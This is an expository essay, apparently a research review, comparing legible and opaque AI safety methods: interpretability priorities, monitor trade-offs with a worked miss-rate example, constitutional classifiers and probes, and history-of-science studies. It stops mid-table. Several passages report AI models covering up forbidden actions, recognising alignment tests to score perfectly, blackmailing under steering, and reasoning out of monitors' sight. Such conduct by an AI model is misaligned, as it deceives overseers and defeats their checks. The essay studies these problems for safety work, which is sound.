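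Every step of the Gemini investigation was easy to follow, and another group could repeat it on other models and find where the explanation no longer held. A preference for whatever works therefore often favours the method that is easier to understand. One practical reason, according to Nanda and colleagues, is that each layer of complexity brings more settings to tune, more code and more places for bugs. They would choose an opaque method when it measurably performs better, as the large model judge did in Cooney and colleagues' comparison of lie detectors.

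The team also no longer thinks that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods that read its outputs. It now thinks that both can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis and from combining several kinds of evidence. Developers already combine methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation in the layers above.

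### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after the DeepMind statement, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. This plan is close to the programme Olah had long promoted. The team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying how models think at several levels of abstraction.

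The main reason is that Anthropic needs help from interpretability now. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. He also worries that models will do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text will catch less. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, because alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

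According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that do this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, to help audit Claude Opus 4.6, even though the autoencoder's training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

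Anthropic is therefore relying, in a supporting role, on methods that its own researchers only partly understand. But the update gives little support to the view that explanations don't matter, because much of the new work consists of finding root causes and explaining them to the public. The update also reflects one team's decision about its own time, made as real incidents accumulated, so it is better evidence of how urgent the near-term problems are than of whether the long-term plan would eventually have succeeded.

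### Breiman's two cultures

The idea that a model should be judged by its predictions is much older than this dispute. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman divided researchers into two groups. The first, which he estimated included nearly all statisticians, assumes a fairly simple equation for how nature produced the data, fits it, and draws conclusions from it. The second treats nature's process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well on data held back for testing. Breiman complained that the first group's conclusions were about the equation, which might be a poor imitation of nature.

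Leo Breiman thought that readable models are usually less accurate. A single decision tree is easy to read. The random forest, which he invented, combines the votes of many trees and is almost impossible to read. On a standard test of recognising printed letters, the forest made errors about 3% of the time and the single tree about 12%.

But Breiman denied that choosing the forest meant giving up knowledge. On a small set of hepatitis patients, a forest was wrong about 12% of the time when predicting which patients would die, compared with about 17% for logistic regression, and the two methods disagreed about which measurements mattered most. He trusted the forest's answer more because the forest predicted better. He could get that answer without understanding the forest's inner workings, by scrambling one measurement at a time and seeing how much the accuracy fell. People can therefore learn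 something from an opaque model if they can run experiments on it.

Breiman, who used the name "Rashomon" before Rudin did, saw the existence of many equally accurate models as a warning against believing the explanation that any one of them suggests. Rudin hoped that one of those models would be simple. Both may be right, in which case a readable model can be accurate and still give a false picture of what produced the data.

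In one of the replies printed with the article, the statistician David Cox pointed out that people often need predictions about conditions quite unlike those in their data, such as the course of an epidemic that has only just begun. He argued that without some understanding of the underlying process, predictions become less reliable the further they go from the data. Held-back data is little help because it comes from the same source as the training data. Safety researchers face much the same problem when they test methods on today's models in order to protect people from future ones.

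### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made a related argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that build in what people know about a problem. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to massive search. The same happened later in Go, where learning from self-play also mattered. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

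Sutton's essay does not quite support the claim, often drawn from it, that understanding is a waste of time. The methods that lost had human knowledge of chess or speech built into them, and some of the winning methods, such as game-tree search, were quite easy to explain. Studying a trained network can also improve the kind of methods Sutton favours. Potts notes that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

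Sutton's essay also complicates the case for using whatever works best now. In his account, building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying, but progress later levels off while general methods keep improving as computing power gets cheaper. Someone who had funded whichever chess program or speech recogniser was ahead at the time would often have chosen an approach that was later overtaken. The essay therefore supports betting on methods that will scale, which requires predicting how methods will improve as well as measuring how they perform now.

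Applying the lesson from capability to safety raises another problem. Search and learning both depend on a reliable signal that is easy to obtain millions of times, such as a win or loss in chess or the number of wrong words in speech recognition. A chess program's weaknesses also show when it loses, whereas a model that deceives its overseers leaves no record of failure. Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them. If Anthropic had spent more computing power on that score, it would have been improving a number that no longer measured what it cared about.

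Where researchers know the right answers, the bitter lesson probably holds for safety too. For instance, Hollinsworth and colleagues' opaque axial probe kept improving with more labelled transcripts of AI agents. But the researchers knew how to label those transcripts because they had instructed the agents to misbehave. Nobody has a comparable supply of labelled examples of models that deceive people without being instructed to.

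### Whether proxy tasks track the real goal

The DeepMind position therefore depends on proxy tasks that track the goals they stand for. *Goodhart's law* says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it, and critics think this threatens the whole approach. A blog post called *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field cannot measure its progress by both understanding and practical results, because "the metric one eats the other". It says natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and the model that writes the explanations can make up thoughts that were never there. The post recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

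The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports this criticism, since the DeepMind team spent months improving a number without knowing what it meant. But the team was trying to understand networks at the time, and researchers with that goal also need a measure of progress, which can mislead them just as badly. The demand to choose one side also seems too strong. When a proxy task tests a prediction that follows from an explanation, as with the refusal direction, a better score is evidence of better understanding.

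*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, broadly supports the DeepMind team's change of course but notes that the team does not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. The team warns about Goodhart's law and tells researchers to attack their own proxies, and the review asks who should do this, when, and how.

The Sonnet 4.5 work shows how easily this could happen. Nanda and colleagues report that it began with curiosity about what would happen if Lindsey's team steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Many different vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not make it blackmail anyone. If a team had chosen "the model stops mentioning tests" as its proxy task, all of these vectors would have scored equally well, even though some may have left the model still believing it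 was in a test. Choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would also have been wrong, because the researchers were trying to measure how much the model misbehaved. They had to keep experimenting until they had a better sense of what was going on.

Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team thinks his group can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

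As safeguards, the DeepMind team tells researchers to keep asking what they would miss by looking only at the proxy, to try their methods on different kinds of data, and to replace a proxy that no longer fits the North Star. Researchers can also make a task harder on purpose. For example, they can avoid reading a model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model, which imitates people overseeing a system much cleverer than themselves. When no good proxy exists, the team usually prefers to wait. It has held off on studying deception in future models that might reason in vectors instead of words, because nobody knows what such models will look like.

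The team also acknowledges flaws in tasks it likes. In one, researchers had to discover a goal that others had trained into a model. The researchers had a dataset in which a small fraction of documents were obviously suspicious, so some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The team doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal.

Someone noticed that flaw by thinking about how the solutions worked and how a real case would differ. All of the safeguards rely on this kind of thinking, so a team that chooses methods by their results still has to understand its tests, even if it doesn't have to understand its methods. A detector with an opaque mechanism may be good enough if people can read its specification, know exactly which cases it caught, and have good reason to think the dangerous cases will resemble them.

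A method's result is easier to check when it finds a problem than when it finds none. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes an earlier remark by Nanda that interpretability may "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Other methods have the same limitation. When steering brought out misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic could check the transcripts to see whether the problem was real. If steering had brought out nothing, Anthropic would not have known whether the model was safe or it had used the wrong steering vector.

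## The case for deploying one kind of method and researching the other

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* are both mainly about how researchers should spend their time. On the third view, the right choice depends on conditions such as how soon a method has to work, and a developer can deploy whichever method misses the least today while its researchers improve another.

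### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues try to specify those conditions. They sort research on the inner workings of models into six "orientations" (research programmes with their own goals and assumptions) and rate each one.

| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve practical safety problems without complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
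| Ambitious | Understand a model's mechanisms completely | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities and internal structures form during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Use the course of training to predict and prevent bad behaviour | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Have AI systems do the analysis | Short | Medium | Low |

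Only ambitious work gets a high rating for robustness to deception, and its other two ratings are poor. The high rating presumably describes what complete understanding would provide, since Barez and colleagues also write that results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. All the ratings are broad judgements, and other researchers rate the methods differently. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) rate the scalability of mechanistic interpretability as medium, although they also write that some of its tools don't yet scale to the most capable models.

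Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic work to teams that want safety measures now, and ambitious work to anyone whose main goal is a long-term guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. A company that trains its own models may get more from studying how behaviour develops during training, because it has the intermediate versions of the model, which outsiders usually lack.

Barez and colleagues also expect people to combine orientations. For example, AI systems could explain a model's features in bulk while human experts check a random sample of perhaps 5%, without knowing which explanations the automated checks flagged. A model's account of itself could suggest hypotheses for other methods to test, but they would not accept it as evidence that the model has no hidden goal.

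This advice helps a team that already knows what it wants, but it doesn't help a funder decide how many teams to support in each orientation. Barez and colleagues call that an open challenge, and apparently not a technical one.

One commenter on Gao's post suggested that no single laboratory has to resolve the choice. The commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, believing that the field would progress better this way than if everyone followed the same approach, as long as both teams kept publishing. Gao answered that the post was a personal opinion and might not represent OpenAI's interpretability team. The commenter admitted to simplifying but still hoped that people would diversify. Such diversity has since become a little less certain, because Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards near-term work.

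### An illustration with two monitors

How much a developer gains by deploying one kind of method and researching the other depends on how fast each kind improves. Suppose a developer's AI agents cause 100 failures during each research cycle. An opaque monitor misses 20% of the failures at first, and each cycle lowers its miss rate by a tenth. A legible monitor misses 40% at first, and each cycle lowers its miss rate by three tenths. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that legible methods improve faster, which only evidence from real research can settle.

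A legible method can start behind on some tasks but not on others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons in language models by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. When used to detect harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used to steer a model's behaviour, they did about as well as trained methods.

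| Period | Opaque misses | Legible misses | Opaque, running total | Legible, running total | Opaque for three periods, then legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 54.2 | 87.6 | 54.2 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 68.8 | 101.3 | 67.9 |
| 9 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 122.5 | 128.0 | 94.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 130.3 | 129.6 | 96.2 |

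After three cycles the legible monitor misses 13.7% of failures and the opaque one 14.6%, so the legible monitor is the better one to use from the fourth period onwards. But it misses more failures than the opaque monitor in the first three periods, and if used from the start, its total misses fall below the opaque monitor's only in the tenth period. Deploying the opaque monitor for three periods and then switching gives 96 misses over ten periods, compared with about 130 for either monitor alone.

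The timing of the switch doesn't have to be exact. Switching one period late adds about one miss, and switching one period early adds between three and four.

In general, let the opaque monitor's miss rate start at a and fall by a fraction r each cycle. Let the legible monitor's start at b and fall by a fraction s, where b is larger than a and s is larger than r. After n cycles the miss rates are a(1 − r)ⁿ and b(1 − s)ⁿ, so the legible monitor misses less once

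n > ln(b/a) ÷ ln((1 − r)/(1 − s))

In the example this is ln 2 ÷ ln(0.9/0.7), or about 2.8, so the legible monitor needs three whole cycles.

The legible monitor has to improve faster to catch up in total misses than to catch up in misses per cycle. Total misses level off at a/r for the opaque monitor and b/s for the legible one, which are 200 and 133 in the example. The legible monitor's total can therefore catch up only if s/r is greater than b/a. In the example it starts with twice as many misses, so its miss rate has to fall by more than twice the percentage that the opaque monitor's does each cycle. If it fell by only 15% per cycle, the legible monitor would still become the better one after 13 cycles, but its total would never catch up. A developer who uses the opaque monitor until the legible one becomes better avoids the legible monitor's early misses, so switching reduces total misses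 whenever the legible monitor improves faster and there is enough time left to use it.

### Where the illustration breaks down

The example assumes that both monitors improve at full speed, which takes two full research programmes. A developer that can afford only one could spend its whole research budget on the legible monitor and deploy the opaque one, unimproved, for the first two periods. That gives 102 misses over ten periods, still well below 130.

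Splitting the research budget equally does much worse. If half the budget produces half the rate of improvement, the developer ends up with 154 misses even if it always uses the better monitor, which is more than if it had funded and deployed only the opaque one. In this example, then, it is a good idea to deploy one method while researching the other, but not to divide the research budget between them. This result assumes that the rate of improvement is proportional to funding. If a team makes less progress with its second million than with its first, splitting the budget looks better, and the commenter's hope for a diverse field makes more sense.

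Some methods also improve mainly through use. Anthropic runs automated safety classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that user feedback helps refine them. If the legible monitor could improve only in this way, then without being deployed it would still miss 40% of failures when the time came to switch. The developer could run it on real traffic without acting on its verdicts (engineers call this shadow deployment). This would show how often the monitor raises an alarm, but its mistakes would not affect users, so users would not report them.

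A legible method may stop improving. If the legible monitor could never get below 15%, it would reach that level after three cycles. The opaque monitor would be at 14.6% by then, so the developer would never have a reason to switch to the legible one.

The AI systems also change. If a new model arrived every three periods and reset both monitors to their starting miss rates, the legible one would never have the lower miss rate. If people's understanding carried over, as Gao expects, only the opaque monitor would be reset, and the legible one would do even better than in the example. Some changes mainly hurt easily understood methods, such as reading a model's chain of thought. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

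Finally, the developer has to know both miss rates to see when they cross. Researchers can measure them on planted failures, but nobody can count the real failures that both monitors missed.

### A written specification for a trained classifier

A single method can also combine a part that people can understand with a part they can't. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one example, a set of Anthropic classifiers that check users' requests and a model's replies and block content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

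People write the *constitution*, a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. Someone who has never trained a classifier can read these rules and object to what they permit or restrict.

The classifiers learn the rest from examples. A language model writes questions and answers that cover the constitution's categories, and the team translates and paraphrases them to produce more. The team also adds harmless material collected from contractors, then trains a language model to tell harmful content from harmless. When checking a reply, the trained model estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

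Sharma and colleagues point out that people can read the constitution to see what the classifiers are meant to do. The classifiers may behave differently, because they learned from examples and could have drawn the line somewhere else. The constitution is a legible specification, but the mechanism trained to follow it is opaque, so the developer still has to test whether it does.

The team can change what the classifiers block by editing the rules, generating new examples and training again, or by moving the thresholds by hand. The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later system covering the same kinds of weapons wrongly refused about 1.74%. By then the team had greatly expanded the list of permitted content, but it had also reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came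 from rewriting the rules. A version that dealt only with chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a more deliberate rewrite. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier so broad that it flagged almost every biology question, and the system passed flagged questions to a less capable model. The company estimates that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the meantime, its researchers rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, took comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the updated system passed about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model.

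In this case, Anthropic did what the third view recommends and deployed a crude safeguard while it researched a better one. But both classifiers were the same kind of hybrid, so the case supports separating deployment from research more than it supports understandable methods. The evidence is also clearer about false alarms than about misses, because Anthropic reports that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses, but gives no rate.

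A model can also follow written rules without being retrained on them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) has a language model read the whole constitution every time it judges a conversation, so an edit can take effect without any training. The rules for harassment alone run to more than 300 lines. The same document is also used to generate guidelines for human labellers, customer documentation and test sets. Sharma and colleagues preferred trained classifiers because they cost less to run and because training let the team fix weaknesses systematically.

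### Adding a probe

In 2025 Sharma and colleagues noted that the labelled examples made from a constitution could also train other safeguards, such as linear probes. Anthropic researchers soon did this. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The probe added almost no computation because it reused activations that the model had to compute anyway.

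Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a full system around such a probe. The probe reads activations from every layer and checks each conversation as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation too. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

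On recorded test conversations, combining the probe with a small classifier caught more harmful content than either did alone. The probe's scores also agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. A developer may therefore do better by deploying both a simple method and an opaque one than by deploying just one of them.

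The probe takes little compute, but it doesn't make the system much easier to understand because, like other linear probes, it uses activations whose meaning nobody has specified. Its training labels came from another opaque classifier, although the team found that labels taken directly from the constitution's examples worked about as well.

Using more than about a quarter of the training examples did not improve the probe, whereas Sharma and colleagues' language-model classifiers kept improving with more data and larger models. The probe did improve when the researchers gave it more layers as input, averaged its scores over 16 tokens and changed how training weighted each token. They changed the weighting because they had realized that a conversation can begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, so ordinary training would push the probe to treat the harmless opening as suspicious. Their understanding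 of a simple method helped them improve it after more data had stopped helping. This single case doesn't show which kind of method improves faster overall.

The finished system saves computing more clearly than it reduces refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% and reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, down 87% from the original's 0.38%. But when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. A two-stage system without the probe refused even less, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computing. The systems guarded different Claude models, so small differences in refusals may not mean much.

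The team measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment during December 2025. The team also suggests that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers. Outside researchers can't easily supply such data, so a laboratory with a widely used product keeps this advantage even if it publishes its methods.

Other teams have nevertheless built on both parts of the design. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier, starts from a constitution that its makers fixed before generating any training examples. For each kind of harm, the constitution also lists legitimate purposes to protect, such as journalism and victim support. The makers use these to write harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary.

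Google DeepMind arrived at a similar use of probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe decides the clear cases, and a language model, which takes more compute, judges those whose scores fall between two thresholds. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, describes the work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as independent and the designs as strikingly similar. But the Gemini paper cites Anthropic's 2025 study of the idea, so the similarity may come partly from published work. The similarity also suggests that laboratories with the same practical needs may converge on similar designs without being told to. Having a range of approaches may therefore require funding some that no product needs yet.

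## Whether cumulative progress has needed understanding: evidence from science and technology

People who prefer legible methods assume that later researchers build more on what they understand. Much of that argument relies on analogies, which support different conclusions, as Zittrain's aspirin and LeCun's steam engine do. Historians, anthropologists and economists have studied the question more directly, but some of their best evidence is about how easily people can get earlier work, which is a slightly different question from whether they understand it.

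### Why some techniques stop improving

The economic historian Joel Mokyr wrote *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) mainly to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain in about 1750 and later spread through the Western world. According to a review for the Independent Institute, he divides useful knowledge into two kinds. *Propositional knowledge* is general knowledge of nature, such as the properties of atmospheric pressure, and *prescriptive knowledge* is knowledge of technique, such as how to build a steam engine. A technique's *epistemic base* is the propositional knowledge that supports it.

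At its narrowest, the base is just the knowledge that the technique works. Mokyr accepts that people can invent valuable things with so little knowledge, so the telescope and the steam engine are consistent with his view. But he argues that if nobody knows why a technique works, people can improve it only by trial and error, and they struggle to adapt it when conditions change. He thinks earlier bursts of invention petered out for this reason, and that the one after 1750 kept going because the base was widening.

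Part of the benefit of understanding is knowing what not to try. *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity*, an article about his work, quotes him on inventors who "do not know what will not work" and so waste years on perpetual motion or on turning base metals into gold.

The same article mentions fertiliser, a good example of a base getting wider. For centuries farmers knew that manure and a rotation with clover kept a field productive, but they didn't know why, and they could learn little from the practice about what else to try. During the nineteenth century, chemists and field researchers established that crops need nitrogen in a form their roots can absorb. In the 1880s Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth showed that bacteria in the roots of plants like clover capture nitrogen from the air. Once people knew that manure and clover both supplied nitrogen, they could look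 for other sources. By 1913 a German factory was making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, using high pressure and a metal catalyst, a method that trying different kinds of clover would not have led to.

Theory also misled people. Justus von Liebig, the most famous agricultural chemist of the 1840s, believed that air and rain supplied crops with enough nitrogen. Partly for that reason, the mineral fertiliser he helped bring to market in 1845 failed. Researchers at Rothamsted in England corrected him by growing wheat with and without added nitrogen and comparing the harvests.

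Other historians give theory less credit for industrial growth. Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal were profitable there first. On this account, inventors mostly needed a reason to keep improving a machine. John Harris stressed the skills of workers in coal-burning industries, many of which nobody could write down. Foreigners who wanted those skills had to hire the workers or come and watch them.

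Inventors also learned from one another's unfinished work. *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) lists historical studies of such "collective invention" in blast furnaces, Cornish pumping engines, Bessemer steel, silk production and aviation. If sharing was enough to keep those techniques improving, a wide epistemic base may have mattered less than Mokyr thinks.

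Mokyr's own theory includes a role for sharing knowledge. He argues that knowledge helps only if the people who need it can find it, afford it and trust it, and he attributes much of industrial growth to contact between people who studied nature and people who made things. Including sharing makes his thesis more plausible but harder to test. Britain gained better theories, cheaper access to them and stronger reasons to invent over the same decades, so it is difficult to tell from the history how much each contributed.

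### A wheel that got faster while understanding stood still

Anthropologists have a rival account of how techniques improve, in which each generation keeps whatever small changes happen to help. The design of a good hunting bow involves many interacting variables, and the people who make one usually can't explain the whole design. On this account, the bow became excellent over many generations without anyone ever understanding it.

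Researchers in Lille tested this in an experiment published in 2019. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and let it roll down a sloping track about a metre long. Each weight could sit in any of 12 positions, allowing 12⁴ (20,736) different wheels. The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and how good a start it gets. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin. Weights placed off-centre, towards the top and the front, give it a better start but make it harder to spin, so the fastest wheel is a compromise.

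The researchers recruited 140 people from universities in Lille and arranged half of them in 14 chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Each person's pay depended partly on how the next person did, so they had a reason to leave something useful behind.

After the five attempts, each person looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted whether one would be faster, and which one, or whether there would be no difference. Someone guessing at random would get 3.3 right on average.

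The wheels' average speed on each person's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first people in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains had closed roughly 70% of the gap after trying at most 25 wheels each. Meanwhile, the average score on the prediction test did not really change, going from 4.60 to 4.47.

The other 70 people, in another 14 chains, could also leave a written theory of up to 340 characters, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the first chains, though they should have improved faster if understanding drives improvement. The last people in these chains understood the wheel slightly better than their counterparts in the other chains, but the researchers considered the difference minor.

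The theories did change what people tried. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 got a theory about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 got one about placing them off-centre, 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got something irrelevant. People who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on test questions about that principle and worse on questions about the other one. People who had inherited the off-centre theory showed the reverse pattern.

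This probably happened because they built only balanced wheels and so never saw what an off-centre wheel does. Some people with no inherited theory also happened to build only balanced wheels, and their understanding was one-sided in the same way.

The narrowing did no harm on average, because people lost on one principle what they gained on the other. A bow has many more variables, so a theory about one of them might lead people to overlook a great deal. Liebig's fertiliser was a costly example of the same mistake.

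However, a correct theory also narrows the search, which is why Mokyr values it. Someone who knew both principles could put the bottom and rear weights next to the axle and vary only the other two, which leaves 144 of the 20,736 possible wheels, but someone who knew only the principle about the axle would rule out the fastest wheels. The experiment provides little evidence of how much a good theory helps, because so few people received one. It tested short theories that novices wrote after five attempts, whereas the chemistry behind artificial fertiliser had survived decades of criticism and field trials.

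### The reply about technical reasoning

François Osiurak and colleagues, psychologists who study how people use tools, argue that participants in the Lille experiment knew more than its results suggest. They think technology improves because people can reason about physical objects and foresee how an action will affect those objects, even when they can't put that reasoning into words. In 2021 they reported a partial replication in which people's understanding of the wheel did increase as the wheel got faster.

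The two experiments conflict on whether understanding grew, but less on whether people needed any, because the Lille participants had useful intuitions from the start. They scored above chance from the first generation, and in both sets of chains they tended to build wheels that were either balanced or weighted towards the top and front, which are sensible designs to try. The Lille researchers say these intuitions must have sped up the improvement, and that they can't tell whether they came from school, from experience or from something innate.

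So the original result shows that people with fair intuitions can improve a device a lot without their intuitions getting measurably better, but not that people with no understanding could do the same. A version that hid the wheel and had people move four unlabelled sliders, seeing only a speed, would come closer to testing that. It would also be a better model of someone tuning a neural network.

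The chains can also be described as passing down results. Each person inherited two working wheels and an accurate record of their speeds, and the chains improved because people could start from what they inherited. Economists have measured the value of this kind of inheritance in real research.

### Cell lines in a public collection

Biologists often need the same cells or microbes that an earlier team used. Traditionally they wrote to that team for them. The team might be slow or unwilling to help, particularly if the request came from a rival, and the sample might be mislabeled. In the 1970s researchers found that HeLa, an unusually vigorous line of human cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other widely used cell lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

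Public collections store such materials, check their identity and send them to anyone who qualifies. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) tried to measure how much this adds to later research. They could not simply compare papers with and without materials in a collection, because collections tend to acquire materials from important papers. In their data, papers whose materials ended up in the collection received more than twice as many citations as similar papers, even apart from any effect of the transfer to the collection.

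Furman and Stern avoided this problem by finding materials that had moved for unrelated reasons. Two specialised collections went to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest in the world, because the institutes that kept them ran short of money. A third went there when the scientist in charge changed jobs. They matched 108 papers linked to these materials with 108 similar papers from the same journals, and tracked citations to both groups before and after the moves.

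Citations to the papers rose by between 57% and 135% after the transfer, depending on how Furman and Stern calculated the increase. The effect grew over time, from around 40% in the first few years to more than 125% after ten. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a gain of 70% for papers in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones. A plausible reason for the difference is that researchers had less cause to trust a result from an obscure journal until an independent body had checked the cells.

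The newly available cells seem to have led scientists to do more research, rather than merely switch from similar cells. Switching should have reduced citations to the same scientists' closely related papers, but those citations rose.

The transfer gave scientists an easier way to get a sample and better grounds for believing it was the right one. The cells had already been available on request, so access changed only in degree. The better grounds for identifying a sample have something in common with legible evidence, since they let an outsider check a claim. But the transfer taught nobody anything new about how the cells worked, and someone can be certain which cell line is in a tube without knowing why it behaves as it does.

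Furman and Stern also describe a microbe that a collection kept for years before anyone had a practical use for it. Scientists found *Thermus aquaticus* in a Yellowstone hot spring in the late 1960s. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used its heat tolerance in developing the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA. Nobody could have cited that use in 1970 as a reason to keep the sample.

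### Engineered mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted the mice had to negotiate a licence, report their progress to DuPont each year and accept that the company might have a claim on their discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to drop these conditions for academic research. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), scientists then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

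In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used the change as a natural experiment. They linked 2,171 kinds of mice to the papers that first described them. Of these kinds, 130 were Cre-lox or Onco mice, and nearly all the rest were "knock-out" mice, which scientists make by another method that the agreements did not cover. Biologists normally cite the original paper when they use a mouse, so citations are a rough measure of its use.

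In this early version of the study, annual citations to the affected papers rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years after an adjustment period and 43% later. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited that mouse before rose by 38%, while citations by those who already had rose by 13%, too little to distinguish from chance.

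The newcomers also used the mice to study new topics. Murray and colleagues counted keywords that had never appeared in an earlier paper citing the same mouse. Such keywords normally become rarer the longer a mouse has been in use, as its users settle into a few topics, but they became more common again for the Cre-lox and Onco mice.

Openness might have discouraged people from making new tools, because they would have less control over them afterwards. The published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. That is reassuring about academic biology, but it is weaker evidence about companies, because academic scientists also work for recognition and draw on public funds.

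Of these studies, this one isolates the effect of access most cleanly, because the mice and their published descriptions stayed the same and only the cost and legal conditions changed.

### A contest with open and hidden code

Boudreau and Lakhani ran an experiment on a website where programmers compete to solve problems. The problem came from Harvard Medical School and was to work out which gene segments made up each of many genetic sequences. A program's score depended on its accuracy and speed, and programmers could submit as many attempts as they liked over two weeks.

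They divided 733 people at random into three groups of similar skill. In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end, but everyone could see the scores. In the second, everyone could see the full source code of every submission as soon as it came in. The third group worked in secret for a week and in the open for the next.

| | Hidden until the end | Hidden, then open | Open throughout |
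|---|---|---|---|
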